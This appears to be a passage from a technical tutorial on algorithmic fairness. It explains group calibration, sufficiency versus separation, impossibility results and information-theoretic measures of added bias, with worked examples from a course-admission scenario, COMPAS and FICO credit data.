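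Newer models can be much better calibrated. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks with errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. That task involves no groups of people, and the models saw other agents' results before estimating. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) compared groups using sentences about LGBTQ people, and found that most models had larger calibration errors when a sentence mentioned a trans or lesbian identity. It tested what models associate with an identity and didn't have them predict anyone's outcome, so it is only indirect evidence about scoring applicants. A lender who wants to score applicants with a current language model would have to collect outcomes and run the comparison by group.

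### Bins

Most scores take too many values for an auditor to compare groups at each one, so auditors sort people into bins by score. Two groups can have different average scores within the same bin. Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and in the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 most of group 1 scores about 0.58 and most of group 2 scores about 0.44. The outcome rates in the bin will then be about 58% and 44%, and the 14-point gap comes from the binning. Auditors can avoid this problem by comparing each group's outcome rate in the bin with that group's mean score there.

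Official categories such as "low", "medium" and "high" risk have the same effect. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out that if everyone faces the same cut-offs on a calibrated score, the distortion never exceeds one step on the coarse scale. The gap between men and women on COMPAS is two steps, so rounding to ten categories can't explain it. But if the cut-offs differ by group, the categories can look calibrated even though people with equal risk are placed in different ones.

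Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin or a group. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, sort people into "pockets" with similar values of the features that predict the outcome, and check the average error in each pocket. They applied this to synthetic data based on a score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, after converting the score into a prediction of chronic illness. The prediction had no detectable error overall, but it underestimated illness in a pocket holding a third of the data and overestimated it elsewhere. Black patients were over-represented in the underestimated pocket, and a gap between Black and white patients remained inside it.

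In APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, the same method found a low-risk subgroup that made up half of the patient stays and had a predicted mortality more than twice the actual rate.

Splitting a group into bins also increases the sampling error in its observed rates. If half the people in a bin have outcome 1, a perfectly calibrated score will miss the observed rate by about 1.3 points on average when the bin holds 1,000 people, and by 5.6 points when it holds 50. Misses in either direction add to calibration error, so small groups look worse calibrated than large ones even when they aren't. Results can also change a great deal with the sample. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) found that a model's calibration was far worse for African American patients on the public subsample of eICU, a database of intensive-care records. On the full data, calibration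 was quite good, though still somewhat worse for these patients.

Modenesi and colleagues test a pocket only if each group in it has at least 100 people and at least 10 expected cases of each outcome, based on the predictions. They label the rest "untested" and never merge pockets to reach these minimums. The top row of the table above, with its relabelled score of 0.9, would miss both minimums because group 2 has only 50 people there, of whom only 5 would be expected not to complete.

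### What a threshold does to a calibrated score

If a score satisfies sufficiency, decisions made by applying a common threshold to it usually don't. Separation, by contrast, is preserved. For example, the relabelled score in the table has values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and is perfectly calibrated in both groups. If the course approves everybody above 0.5, it approves 650 people in group 1, of whom 465 complete, a PPV of 72%. In group 2 it approves 410, of whom 261 complete, a PPV of 64%.

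The PPV is the average score of the approved people, and it differs between the groups because 38% of those approved in group 1 have the top score, against 12% in group 2. NPV is 90% in both groups only because a single score value lies below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, PPV is 90% in both groups, but NPV is 63% in group 1 and 71% in group 2. An auditor who checked only PPV would pass the decisions at 0.7 and fail them at 0.5.

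Real credit scores show the same pattern. Benger and Ligett took FICO scores calibrated by race and applied the most accurate decision rule, with outcome 1 meaning no default. PPV was 0.91 for white applicants and 0.79 for Black applicants. Of the applicants the rule rejected, 20% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants would not have defaulted. Both gaps arise because more of the white applicants' scores are high. The COMPAS gaps at the start of this section fit this pattern too. Re-arrest rates were higher for Black defendants both above and below the cut-off, although the scores meant nearly the same thing for each race. Unequal predictive values therefore don't show that a score is miscalibrated, and an auditor who has the scores should test calibration directly.

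Using a different rule for each group, with some randomness, can often make the decisions satisfy sufficiency anyway. Benger and Ligett give an algorithm that finds the most accurate rules for this. On the FICO data, it gives both groups a PPV of 0.91, and the share of rejected people who would not have defaulted is 0.23 in both. Accuracy falls from 88.2% to 86.8%. The white group's rule can't be a threshold, so some applicants' results depend on chance.

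In the course example, the most accurate solution leaves group 2's decisions alone and admits about 95 of group 1's 350 lowest scorers, picked at random. PPV is then 64% and NPV 90% in both groups, but accuracy falls from 78.6% to 74.8%. The 95 extra students each have a 10% chance of completing and are admitted only to lower their group's PPV, which doesn't seem fairer to anyone.

### Calibrated scores that ignore information

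A score can be calibrated in every group while a lender uses it to discriminate. For example, a lender might approve only applicants who score above 0.86. In each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, half have good credit files and a 95% chance of repaying, and half have poor files and a 65% chance. The lender reads the files for group 1 and scores people 0.95 or 0.65. For group 2 it ignores the files and gives everybody the average, 0.80. Both sets of scores are calibrated, since 800 of group 2's 1,000 members would repay, but the lender approves 500 people from group 1 and nobody from group 2.

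A sufficiency check on the scores finds nothing wrong, because no score value occurs in both groups. A sufficiency check on the decisions would show that 35% of group 1's rejected applicants would default, against 20% of group 2's, but the lender has no outcomes for the people it rejected. With full outcomes, a separation check would fail, because the lender approves 59% of the group 1 applicants who would repay and none of those in group 2.

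A calibrated score can still shut out creditworthy members of one group, even when the lender scores everyone the same way. In an example from *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a bank scores applicants by zip code alone. If Black and white applicants in the same zip code default equally often, the score is calibrated by race. But if Black applicants mostly live in zip codes with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including many who would look creditworthy on their individual records. This resembles redlining, the now illegal practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood.

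Ignoring information can also favour a group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* imagines an official who detains defendants with a risk above 30% and wants to release every white defendant. Twenty per cent of each race would reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but assigns every white defendant a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated, but only Black defendants are detained.

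At the extreme, a score that gives each person their group's base rate is calibrated by group. In the course example, that score is 0.50 for everyone in group 1 and 0.32 for everyone in group 2, so it doesn't distinguish between people in the same group. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) describes a calibrated score that predicts outcomes perfectly in one group and carries no information within the other.

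An auditor can't tell from scores and outcomes alone whether somebody discarded information deliberately or never had any. With the features, the auditor can at least check whether useful information went unused, by testing calibration in smaller subgroups. Among group 2's applicants with good credit files, the lender's score is 0.80 but 95% repay. The optimal score would be calibrated in every subgroup that the features define, so this failure means the score leaves out something the lender could have known, though not necessarily on purpose. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* found no evidence that any organisation deliberately withholds information, but a standard model trained on the Broward County data, without race, predicted violent reoffending slightly better than COMPAS did.

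## Why a predictor rarely passes both checks

Predictor 1 satisfies sufficiency and fails separation. Predictor 2 does the reverse for the same 2,000 applicants. In both groups it approves 80% of the people who complete the course and 20% of those who don't:

| | Group 1, completed | Group 1, did not complete | Group 2, completed | Group 2, did not complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (Ŷ = 1) | 400 | 100 | 256 | 136 |
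| Rejected (Ŷ = 0) | 100 | 400 | 64 | 544 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 320 | 680 |

In group 1 the course approves 500 people, of whom 400 complete it, a PPV of 80%. In group 2 it approves 392, of whom 256 complete it, a PPV of 65%. NPV is 80% in group 1 and 89% in group 2, so sufficiency fails for both approvals and rejections.

The two predictors classify group 1 identically, and each makes 200 mistakes in group 2. Predictor 1 rejects 160 people in group 2 who would complete and approves 40 who would not. Predictor 2 rejects 64 and approves 136, which makes the error rates equal across the groups but the predictive values unequal. No other split of the 200 mistakes would equalise both.

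### The arithmetic for decisions

Suppose a share p of a group completes the course. Approved completers make up TPR × p of the group, and approved non-completers make up FPR × (1 − p), so

PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

With Predictor 2's rates, a base rate of 0.50 gives 0.400/0.500, or 80%, and a base rate of 0.32 gives 0.256/0.392, or 65%.

The odds of completing are the chance of completing divided by the chance of not completing. Among approved people, these odds equal the whole group's odds multiplied by TPR/FPR. If two groups have different odds but the same TPR/FPR, their approved members also have different odds. For Predictor 2, TPR/FPR is 4 in both groups, so the odds rise from 1 to 4 in group 1 and from 0.47 to 1.88 in group 2.

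Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, rearranged the formula to show what equal PPV does to the error rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For Predictor 1, this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in group 1 and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.059 in group 2, which match the counts. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the first factor differs, so the TPR and the FPR can't both be equal. If group 2's TPR rose to 80% and its PPV stayed at 80%, its FPR would be 9.4%, less than half of group 1's 20%. In ProPublica's COMPAS counts, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those base rates, equal PPV and equal TPR would give Black defendants an FPR 1.6 times as high as white defendants'.

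*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) points out that equal PPV and equal error rates no longer conflict when a predictor has no false positives. Suppose the course approves 80% of completers in each group and nobody else. The error rates match, and PPV is 100% in both groups. But among rejected applicants, 17% of group 1 would have completed the course, against 9% of group 2, so the predictor still fails the full sufficiency check.

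### A proof for any kind of prediction

Separation and sufficiency cannot both hold if outcomes depend on group and every combination of group, prediction and outcome occurs. *Classification* proves this for scores as well as decisions.

To see why, suppose that both do hold, and take the people with prediction r and outcome y. Separation means that once we know someone's outcome, the prediction says nothing more about their group. Sufficiency means that once we know the prediction, the outcome says nothing more about their group. Together they give

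P(A = a | Y = y) = P(A = a | Ŷ = r, Y = y) = P(A = a | Ŷ = r)

If r stays fixed and y changes, the right-hand side stays the same, so the left-hand side must too. Group a then makes up the same share of completers as of non-completers, which is possible only if the base rates are equal.

Group 1 makes up 61% of completers and 42% of non-completers. Predictor 2 satisfies separation, so these shares are the same among the applicants it approves (400 of 656 completers and 100 of 236 non-completers). Sufficiency would require the two shares to be equal.

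For 0/1 outcomes, the proof needs only one prediction value that some completers and some non-completers both receive. So when base rates differ, a predictor can pass both checks only if its prediction determines the outcome for everyone. Grazioso and colleagues prove a version for more than two outcomes, which requires one predicted class that some people from each true class receive.

Without such a class, an imperfect predictor can pass both checks. Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* gives an example in which the outcome is the exact sequence of three coin tosses and the prediction is the number of heads, which leaves the order unknown. One group's coins are fair, and the other's land heads a quarter of the time. Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads, whatever the group. Sufficiency holds because, once the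 number of heads is known, the order doesn't depend on group. For example, given two heads, the three possible sequences are equally likely in both groups.

### The version with average scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version of the result that uses a weaker condition than separation. They require calibration by group, the same average score for completers in both groups, and the same average score for non-completers. Separation requires the whole distribution of scores to match, so a score that fails separation can still have equal averages.

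Even this weaker combination is possible only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. Matsui Smola and Smola's short proof uses only averages. Let h be the average score of completers and l the average score of non-completers, the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the average score is l + p(h − l). Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so in the course example

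0.50 = l + 0.50(h − l)
0.32 = l + 0.32(h − l)

Subtracting gives 0.18 = 0.18(h − l), so h − l = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every completer must score 1 and every non-completer 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that whoever sets the scores knows the exact chance of a positive outcome for every combination of features. More data therefore wouldn't remove the conflict unless it included new features that predicted the outcome almost perfectly. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgment.

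### The exceptions, and what they mean for the best score

When base rates are equal, giving everybody the base rate as their score satisfies all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. More informative scores can satisfy them too, but equal base rates don't guarantee it. The lender who read credit files only for group 1 had calibrated scores, and the groups had equal base rates, but the scores failed separation. However, if base rates are equal, any predictor that satisfies separation also satisfies sufficiency.

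Groups rarely have equal base rates in the data that researchers use. In the three datasets that Matsui Smola and Smola study, the base rates differ by 9 points between white and non-white Californians for high income, by 13 points between Black and white defendants for reoffending, and by 20 points between men and women in the Adult income data.

Perfect prediction is the other exception. A predictor that is always wrong also passes both checks, because reversing its decisions makes it perfect.

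The theorem implies that the optimal score fails separation when base rates differ and the features leave some doubt about the outcome, because that score is calibrated for every group that the features identify. For example, under the calibrated score with values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, completers average 0.70 in group 1 and 0.55 in group 2, and non-completers average 0.30 and 0.21. A model can therefore fail the separation check even when a team has trained it well on plentiful data.

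### A calibrated score with separated decisions

The theorem applies when both criteria refer to the same prediction. *Classification* notes that it doesn't rule out using a score that satisfies sufficiency to make a decision that satisfies separation.

The course could use the calibrated score to make decisions that satisfy separation. It would admit everybody who scores 0.9 and nobody who scores 0.1. Among people who score 0.6, it would hold a lottery that admits 32% of group 1 and 69% of group 2. The TPR would then be 60% and the FPR 15% in both groups, and the scores would still be calibrated. But the decisions would fail sufficiency, with a PPV of 80% in group 1 and 65% in group 2. Applicants who score 0.6 would also have very different chances of admission depending on their group.

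Two auditors can correctly report different results for the same system if one tests its scores and the other tests its decisions. Auditors should report which they tested.

### How much conflict remains when the criteria hold approximately

An auditor might accept a small gap on each check. The formula for PPV shows when that is possible. Here is the PPV of predictors that satisfy separation exactly, for groups with three different base rates:

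| TPR and FPR in every group | PPV at base rate 50% | PPV at base rate 45% | PPV at base rate 32% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 80% | 77% | 65% |
| 90% and 10% | 90% | 88% | 81% |
| 95% and 5% | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| 99% and 1% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

When two groups have base rates of 50% and 32%, the gap in PPV falls from 15 points to 5 as the error rates fall from 20% to 5%. With base rates of 50% and 45%, the gap is only 3 points even when the error rates are 20%.

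Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this holds in general. A score can roughly satisfy their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, object to measuring closeness to perfect prediction by the average score of people whose outcome is 1. Suppose 98 of 100 applicants would complete a course, and a predictor approves one completer and one non-completer and rejects everyone else. The calibrated score is 0.50 for approved applicants and 0.99 for rejected ones, so completers average 0.98, which is nearly perfect by this measure. Yet one of the two applicants it approves would not complete the course.

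Gultchin and colleagues proved that when both criteria roughly hold, either TPR, PPV, NPV and the true negative rate are all close to 100% in every group, or all four are close to zero, or the groups have nearly the same base odds. Their theorem assumes that base rates and approval rates stay away from 0% and 100%, so it is of little use for cases like the one with 98 completers.

For a calibrated score, Matsui Smola and Smola's averages satisfy an exact equation. It uses two gaps, which are group 1's average score minus group 2's among completers and the same difference among non-completers. The first gap is weighted by group 2's base rate and the second by one minus that rate. The weighted gaps add up to the base-rate gap multiplied by a measure of group 1's inaccuracy, which is how far its completers' average score falls below 1 plus how far its non-completers' average score lies above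 0. In the course example, 0.32 × 0.15 + 0.68 × 0.088 = 0.108, and 0.18 × (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.108. With these base rates, at least one of the two gaps must therefore be 0.108 or more for any calibrated score that is equally inaccurate in group 1.

### Training for both at once

Those results limit every predictor, but a given predictor may be far from the limit. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, tested whether training could shrink both gaps together. They measured each gap as mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about another, which is zero when the two are independent. The separation gap is the information the prediction gives about group once the outcome is known, and the sufficiency gap is the information the outcome gives about group once the prediction is known.

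The formulas for the two gaps share two terms, so reducing one gap might be expected to reduce the other. Hertweck and Räz trained logistic regressions on the German credit, COMPAS and Adult data, adding one gap at a time to the training loss as a penalty, with weights from 0 to 100. Penalising the separation gap reduced that gap at every weight on German credit and COMPAS, but only at low weights on Adult. Penalising the sufficiency gap barely reduced it, probably because ordinary training had already made it small.

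Penalising one gap mostly failed to reduce the other. Penalising the separation gap gave no reliable improvement in sufficiency, and penalising the sufficiency gap improved separation only on the German credit data, which has just 1,000 people. Penalising the terms the two gaps share didn't give stable improvements either, and penalising one of those terms reduced accuracy substantially. Penalising the predictions' overall dependence on group, the independence criterion, did reduce the separation gap on all three datasets.

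Hertweck and Räz tested only one penalty at a time, on one simple kind of model. Gultchin and colleagues penalised either the separation gap or the sufficiency gap, whichever was larger, and reported better combinations of accuracy, separation and sufficiency than existing methods gave on four datasets, including COMPAS and Adult. So a developer who wants both gaps small should probably train against both. Because a calibrated score will have some unavoidable inequality in error rates, it also seems fairer to ask a vendor whether another score with similar accuracy and calibration would have much less.

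### The best available combinations

For each size of separation gap, Benger and Ligett studied the smallest sufficiency gap that any predictor using the given features can achieve. If the features contain all the information that group membership gives about the outcome, this smallest sufficiency gap falls as the separation gap grows, until it reaches zero.

The curve that joins these points is convex because a developer can pick at random between two predictors for each person and report the choice. The combined predictor's gaps are then weighted averages of the original gaps. Since the curve is convex, a small loss of calibration can reduce the separation gap by a relatively large amount. Both gaps are averages over people, though, so a small group can fare badly without affecting them much.

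Exact sufficiency may be impossible if the features leave out information about the outcome that group membership provides. If the course's features had no relation to group, every score made from them would have the same distribution in both groups. If each score also meant the same chance of completing in both groups, the groups would have the same base rate, but their base rates differ. Benger and Ligett prove that no predictor can satisfy sufficiency whenever the features carry less information about group than the outcome does.

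The order of processing also matters. Benger and Ligett show that the separation gap can't grow when someone computes a new prediction from an existing score alone. A developer who releases only a score that satisfies separation therefore commits every later user to separation, which usually means giving up sufficiency. If the developer instead releases a score that satisfies sufficiency, later users can choose their own point on the curve it allows.

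Decisions that satisfy sufficiency exactly can violate separation by different amounts. Predictor 1 has a TPR gap of 30 points and an FPR gap of 14, while the rule that admits 95 of group 1's lowest scorers by lottery has gaps of 13 and 32. For calibrated scores, Benger and Ligett give a method for finding the decisions that satisfy sufficiency with the smallest violation of separation. They report that these are often about as accurate as the most accurate decisions that satisfy sufficiency.

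### A minimum error for decisions that satisfy separation

Matsui Smola and Smola also bound the error of any decision that satisfies separation. A group's approval rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). When both rates are the same in every group, the gap in approval rates equals the base-rate gap multiplied by TPR − FPR (ignoring signs). A small approval gap then means that TPR and FPR are close together, so the decision barely distinguishes completers from non-completers. With p now the base rate of the whole population, the bound is

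error ≥ min(p, 1 − p) × (1 − approval gap / base-rate gap)

Predictor 2 approves 50% of group 1 and 39.2% of group 2, a gap of 10.8 points, which is 0.6 of the 18-point base-rate gap. Overall, 820 of 2,000 applicants complete, so p is 0.41 and the bound is 0.41 × (1 − 0.6), or 16.4%. Predictor 2's actual error is 20%. It is higher because the bound weights the false positive rate by 41%, while non-completers are 59% of applicants. A predictor with a TPR of 60% and no false positives would have the same approval gap and an error of exactly 16.4%.

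If the course also required equal approval rates, the approval gap would be zero and the error would be at least 41%, which is the error it would get by rejecting everybody.

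## What a failed separation check shows: dependence added by the predictor

Predictor 1 fails the separation check, and so does the best possible score whenever base rates differ and the features leave some doubt about the outcome. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a failure that the model was badly trained. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*. They say that a model without separation has added a dependence between prediction and group that was not present between outcome and group. Later in the paper, they limit this claim to "the binary case".

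If separation fails, then by definition people with the same outcome get different predictions depending on their group, whatever kind of outcome it is. The outcome can't explain the difference because it is the same for all of them. For example, Predictor 1 approves 80% of group 1's completers and 50% of group 2's. All of these people completed the course, so something other than completion must explain the 30-point gap.

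A predictor that fails separation has added a dependence, but this doesn't imply that the prediction reveals more about a person's group than the outcome does, or that the groups are further apart in their predictions than in their outcomes. The paper's theorems concern these two stronger claims, and most of them show that if a check passes, there is a limit on what the predictor can have added.

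### The gap in outcomes and the gap in predictions

Ashurst and colleagues measure the distance between two groups by total variation, which is the average of some quantity in one group minus its average in the other. For a 0/1 quantity the average is the share of ones, so the total variation of the outcome is the difference in base rates, and that of a decision is the difference in approval rates. Introduced total variation (ITV) compares the two, ignoring signs:

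ITV = |gap in average prediction| − |gap in average outcome|

A positive ITV means the predictor has widened the gap, and a negative ITV means it has narrowed it. In the course example, the outcome gap is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18. Predictor 1 approves 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, a gap of 0.30, so its ITV is 0.12. Predictor 2 approves 50% of group 1 and 39.2% of group 2, a gap of 0.108, so its ITV is −0.072. Ashurst and colleagues also define a counterpart for effects that run along particular causal paths, which requires a causal model.

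Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use nearly the same measure for models that grade science answers from English language learners and other students, and they show which errors produce it. A group's approval rate minus its base rate equals its false positives minus its false negatives, each as a share of the whole group. Predictor 1 makes 100 mistakes of each kind in group 1, and they cancel. In group 2 it makes 40 false positives and 160 false negatives, so it approves 120 fewer people than will complete the course, which accounts for all of the 0.12. Wang and colleagues argue that grading models similarly underrate learners who write good answers, because only 3.76% of the learners' responses in their data have high scores, so the model has few examples to learn from.

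Their measure keeps the sign of each gap, but ITV uses only the gap's size. The two can therefore disagree when a predictor reverses the gap. If group 1 leads by 10 points in outcomes and trails by 20 in predictions, their measure is −0.30, which looks like a reduction, while ITV is +0.10 because the gap grew from 10 points to 20.

ITV has sampling error. Each person's score is 1 for a false positive, −1 for a false negative and 0 for a correct decision. When the gap between the groups has the same direction in the predictions as in the outcomes, ITV is the difference between the groups' average scores. For Predictor 1, the standard error is about 0.02, which gives an interval from 0.08 to 0.16.

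### If separation holds, the gap can't widen

Proposition 5 of the paper says that if the outcome is 0 or 1, predictions lie between 0 and 1 and separation holds, then ITV is zero or negative. The proof is short. Let h be the average prediction for people whose outcome is 1 and l the average for people whose outcome is 0. Separation makes h and l the same in both groups. A group with base rate p is a mixture of these two kinds of people, so its average prediction is

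p × h + (1 − p) × l = l + p × (h − l)

The two groups differ only in p. When we subtract one group's average from the other's, the l at the front cancels:

gap in predictions = (p₁ − p₂) × (h − l) = gap in outcomes × (h − l)

Since h and l both lie between 0 and 1, the factor h − l lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying by it can't make the gap larger, so the gap in predictions is at most the gap in outcomes.

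For decisions, h is the TPR and l is the FPR, and this is the formula for the approval gap behind Matsui Smola and Smola's error bound. Predictor 2's factor is 0.6. When base rates differ, ITV is zero only if h − l is 1 or −1, meaning the predictor is always right or always wrong. Any other predictor that satisfies separation narrows the gap.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, treat the decision as a noisy copy of the outcome. Under separation the noise is the same in both groups, which makes their selection rates closer than their outcome rates. In the paper's mortgage example, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, the bank preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones, so a 23-point gap in repayment becomes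 a 9-point gap in preselection. If the TPR and FPR are both 30%, the decision is independent of repayment and the preselection gap disappears.

Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, had already proved the result for 0/1 decisions. They present it as a point in favour of equalised odds, since enforcing that criterion won't make approval rates more unequal than a perfect predictor would.

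If the outcome is 0/1 and two groups' average predictions differ by more than their base rates do, separation must have failed. The check needs only these four numbers, so an auditor can sometimes establish a failure from published totals when a vendor won't release individual records.

For example, ProPublica's error rates and base rates for the COMPAS data imply that about 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants had a higher-risk score, a gap of 24 points. The gap in re-arrests was 12 points. From these two gaps alone, we can tell that the decisions failed separation and roughly doubled the difference between the groups. Barenstein's correction to the data changes the re-arrest gap to 13 points and leaves the gap in higher-risk scores at about 24, so the decisions still roughly double the difference.

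### If sufficiency holds, the gap can't narrow

Proposition 7 is the mirror image, and the proof is the same with the prediction and the outcome swapped. Now the decision must be 0 or 1, and the outcome can be anything between 0 and 1. Sufficiency makes the outcome rate among approved people the same in both groups, and likewise among rejected people. For 0/1 outcomes these rates are PPV and 1 − NPV, so

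gap in outcomes = gap in decisions × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The factor in brackets is again at most 1 in size, so the gap in decisions is at least as large as the gap in outcomes. For Predictor 1, the gap in outcomes is 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18.

Dividing by the bracket instead shows how much a decision rule has to widen the gap if it satisfies sufficiency. The less accurate the rule, the more it must widen it. Here are the gaps in approval rates for the two groups in the course example, with base rates of 50% and 32%, at several levels of accuracy:

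| Accuracy level | Sufficiency holds, with PPV and NPV at this level | Separation holds, with TPR and true negative rate at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45 points | 7.2 points |
| 80% | 30 points | 10.8 points |
| 90% | 22.5 points | 14.4 points |
| 100% | 18 points | 18 points |

The 80% row contains Predictors 1 and 2. In the 70% row, the decisions that satisfy sufficiency approve 50% of group 1 and 5% of group 2, although 32% of group 2 would complete the course. The two columns match only when the decisions contain no mistakes.

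A team that requires its decisions to have equal predictive values across groups also commits itself to a wider gap, perhaps without noticing, so a widened gap doesn't imply that somebody was careless.

Proposition 7 applies only to 0/1 decisions. The uncalibrated score from earlier, with values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, satisfies sufficiency, but its averages are 0.505 in group 1 and 0.397 in group 2. The gap of 0.108 is smaller than the base-rate gap of 0.18. If the scores are relabelled 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the averages equal the base rates and ITV is zero, as it is for any score calibrated by group. If the course then approves everyone with a new score above 0.5, it takes 650 people from group 1 and 410 from group 2, and the gap in approval rates is 0.24.

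### Failing separation while the gap narrows

Proposition 5 doesn't work backwards. Suppose a predictor approves 40% of the non-completers in each group, 60% of the completers in group 1 and 62% of the completers in group 2. The TPRs differ, so separation fails. The approval rates are

- group 1: 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.50
- group 2: 0.32 × 0.62 + 0.68 × 0.40 = 0.47

The gap has shrunk from 0.18 to about 0.03. This predictor is so inaccurate that its noise has removed most of the difference between the groups, and its slight favouring of group 2's completers has removed a little more.

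Violations much larger than two points of TPR can go unnoticed in the same way. In another version of the mortgage example, Bargh and colleagues have the bank preselect 30% of each age group, although the groups' repayment rates differ by 23 points. Among people who would not repay on time, it preselects 26% of the young workers and 10% of the experienced ones.

In both cases the unequal treatment favours the group with the lower base rate, but a predictor can also narrow the gap while harming that group. Suppose the course has only 90 places and gives all of them to group 1. The approval rates are 9% and zero, the gap is half the gap in outcomes, and ITV is −0.09. Nobody from group 2 gets in, though 320 of them would finish. When places are scarce, every group's approval rate is close to zero and the differences between them must be small, so we can learn little about a very selective decision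 from a negative ITV.

The four totals do show that this predictor fails separation, though in a different way. If separation held, both groups would have the same TPR and FPR. Since one group has no approvals, both rates would be zero, and nobody in group 1 would be approved either. A widened gap is therefore one of several signs of a failed separation check, and a predictor can fail the check without one.

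### Outcomes with more than two values

Proposition 5 needs the restriction to 0/1 outcomes. Suppose the course gives grades of 0 for a fail, ½ for a pass and 1 for a distinction, and admits exactly the applicants who would at least pass.

| | Grade 0 | Grade ½ | Grade 1 | Average grade | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.5 | 90% |
| Group 2 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.2 | 30% |

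Separation holds because the grade alone determines the decision. Everyone with a grade of ½ is approved and everyone with a grade of 0 is rejected, whatever their group. But the gap in average grades between the groups is 0.3 and the gap in approval rates is 0.6, so ITV is +0.3.

The proof fails at the step where a group's average prediction depends only on its base rate. With three grades, groups can differ in how people are spread over the grades. Here, the share of people who get a 0 is 60 points higher in one group than in the other, and the share who get a ½ is 60 points lower. Moving 60% of a group from 0 to ½ raises its average grade by 0.3. The decision turns each ½ into a 1, so the same move raises the group's average decision by 0.6.

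A weaker limit still applies. Under separation, the gap in predictions can't exceed the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of outcomes. Here that set is "at least ½", and the difference is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the gap in predictions. Probability theorists call this largest difference the total variation distance, which is not the same as the total variation that Ashurst and colleagues use. Zhao and colleagues point out that for a 0/1 outcome the distance equals the difference in base rates, and this is why the simpler limit works there.

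It would be odd to say this predictor adds a dependence on group, because it applies one rule to everybody's true grade. The gap in averages grew because the decision counts a ½ as a full success, and the same can happen whenever an institution turns a graded outcome into a yes or no. An auditor who works with graded outcomes needs a measure that doesn't depend on the size of the numbers.

### Measuring the added information

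Mutual information, the basis of the separation and sufficiency gaps, is such a measure, because it takes no notice of whether the values are 0, ½ and 1 or three colours. In an appendix, Ashurst and colleagues define introduced mutual information as the information that the prediction gives about group minus the information that the outcome gives about group. They then prove that

added information about group = separation gap − sufficiency gap

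The proof counts the same thing twice. Ask how much the outcome and the prediction together reveal about a person's group. We can learn the outcome first and then the prediction. The total is then what the outcome reveals, plus what the prediction reveals once we know the outcome, and this last part is the separation gap. Or we can learn the prediction first, and the total is what the prediction reveals plus the sufficiency gap. In symbols, with I for mutual information,

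I(Y; A) + I(Ŷ; A | Y) = I(Ŷ; A) + I(Y; A | Ŷ)

Moving I(Y; A) to the right and I(Y; A | Ŷ) to the left gives the result. It holds for any number of groups, outcomes or predictions, and for continuous quantities. Hertweck and Räz had already broken each gap into three terms, and subtracting one breakdown from the other gives this equation. They call I(Y; A) the "legacy" because it depends on the state of the world and no change to the predictor can alter it.

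To compute the terms we need the entropy of a yes/no quantity, −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), where q is the chance of a yes. It measures how uncertain the quantity is, from 0 bits when q is 0 or 1 up to 1 bit when q is one half. Predictor 1 approves 35% of all applicants, which has an entropy of 0.934. Within the groups the approval rates are 50% and 20%, with entropies of 1 and 0.722, or 0.861 on average. Knowing a person's group thus removes 0.073 bits of uncertainty about the decision, and mutual information is symmetric, so the decision reveals 0.073 bits about the group. The other terms come out the same way:

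| Bits | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about group in the outcome | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Information about group in the decision | 0.073 | 0.009 |
| Added information | +0.049 | −0.016 |
| Separation gap | 0.049 | 0 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0 | 0.016 |

For comparison, learning a person's group would give one bit of information, since the two groups are the same size. Compared with the outcomes, Predictor 1's decisions carry three times as much information about group, and Predictor 2's carry about a third as much.

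Neither gap can be negative, so there are four cases:

| Separation gap | Sufficiency gap | What the prediction reveals about group, compared with the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The same | A perfect predictor |
| Positive | Zero | More | Predictor 1 |
| Zero | Positive | Less | Predictor 2 |
| Positive | Positive | More if the separation gap is larger, less if the sufficiency gap is larger | The predictor with TPRs of 60% and 62%: less |

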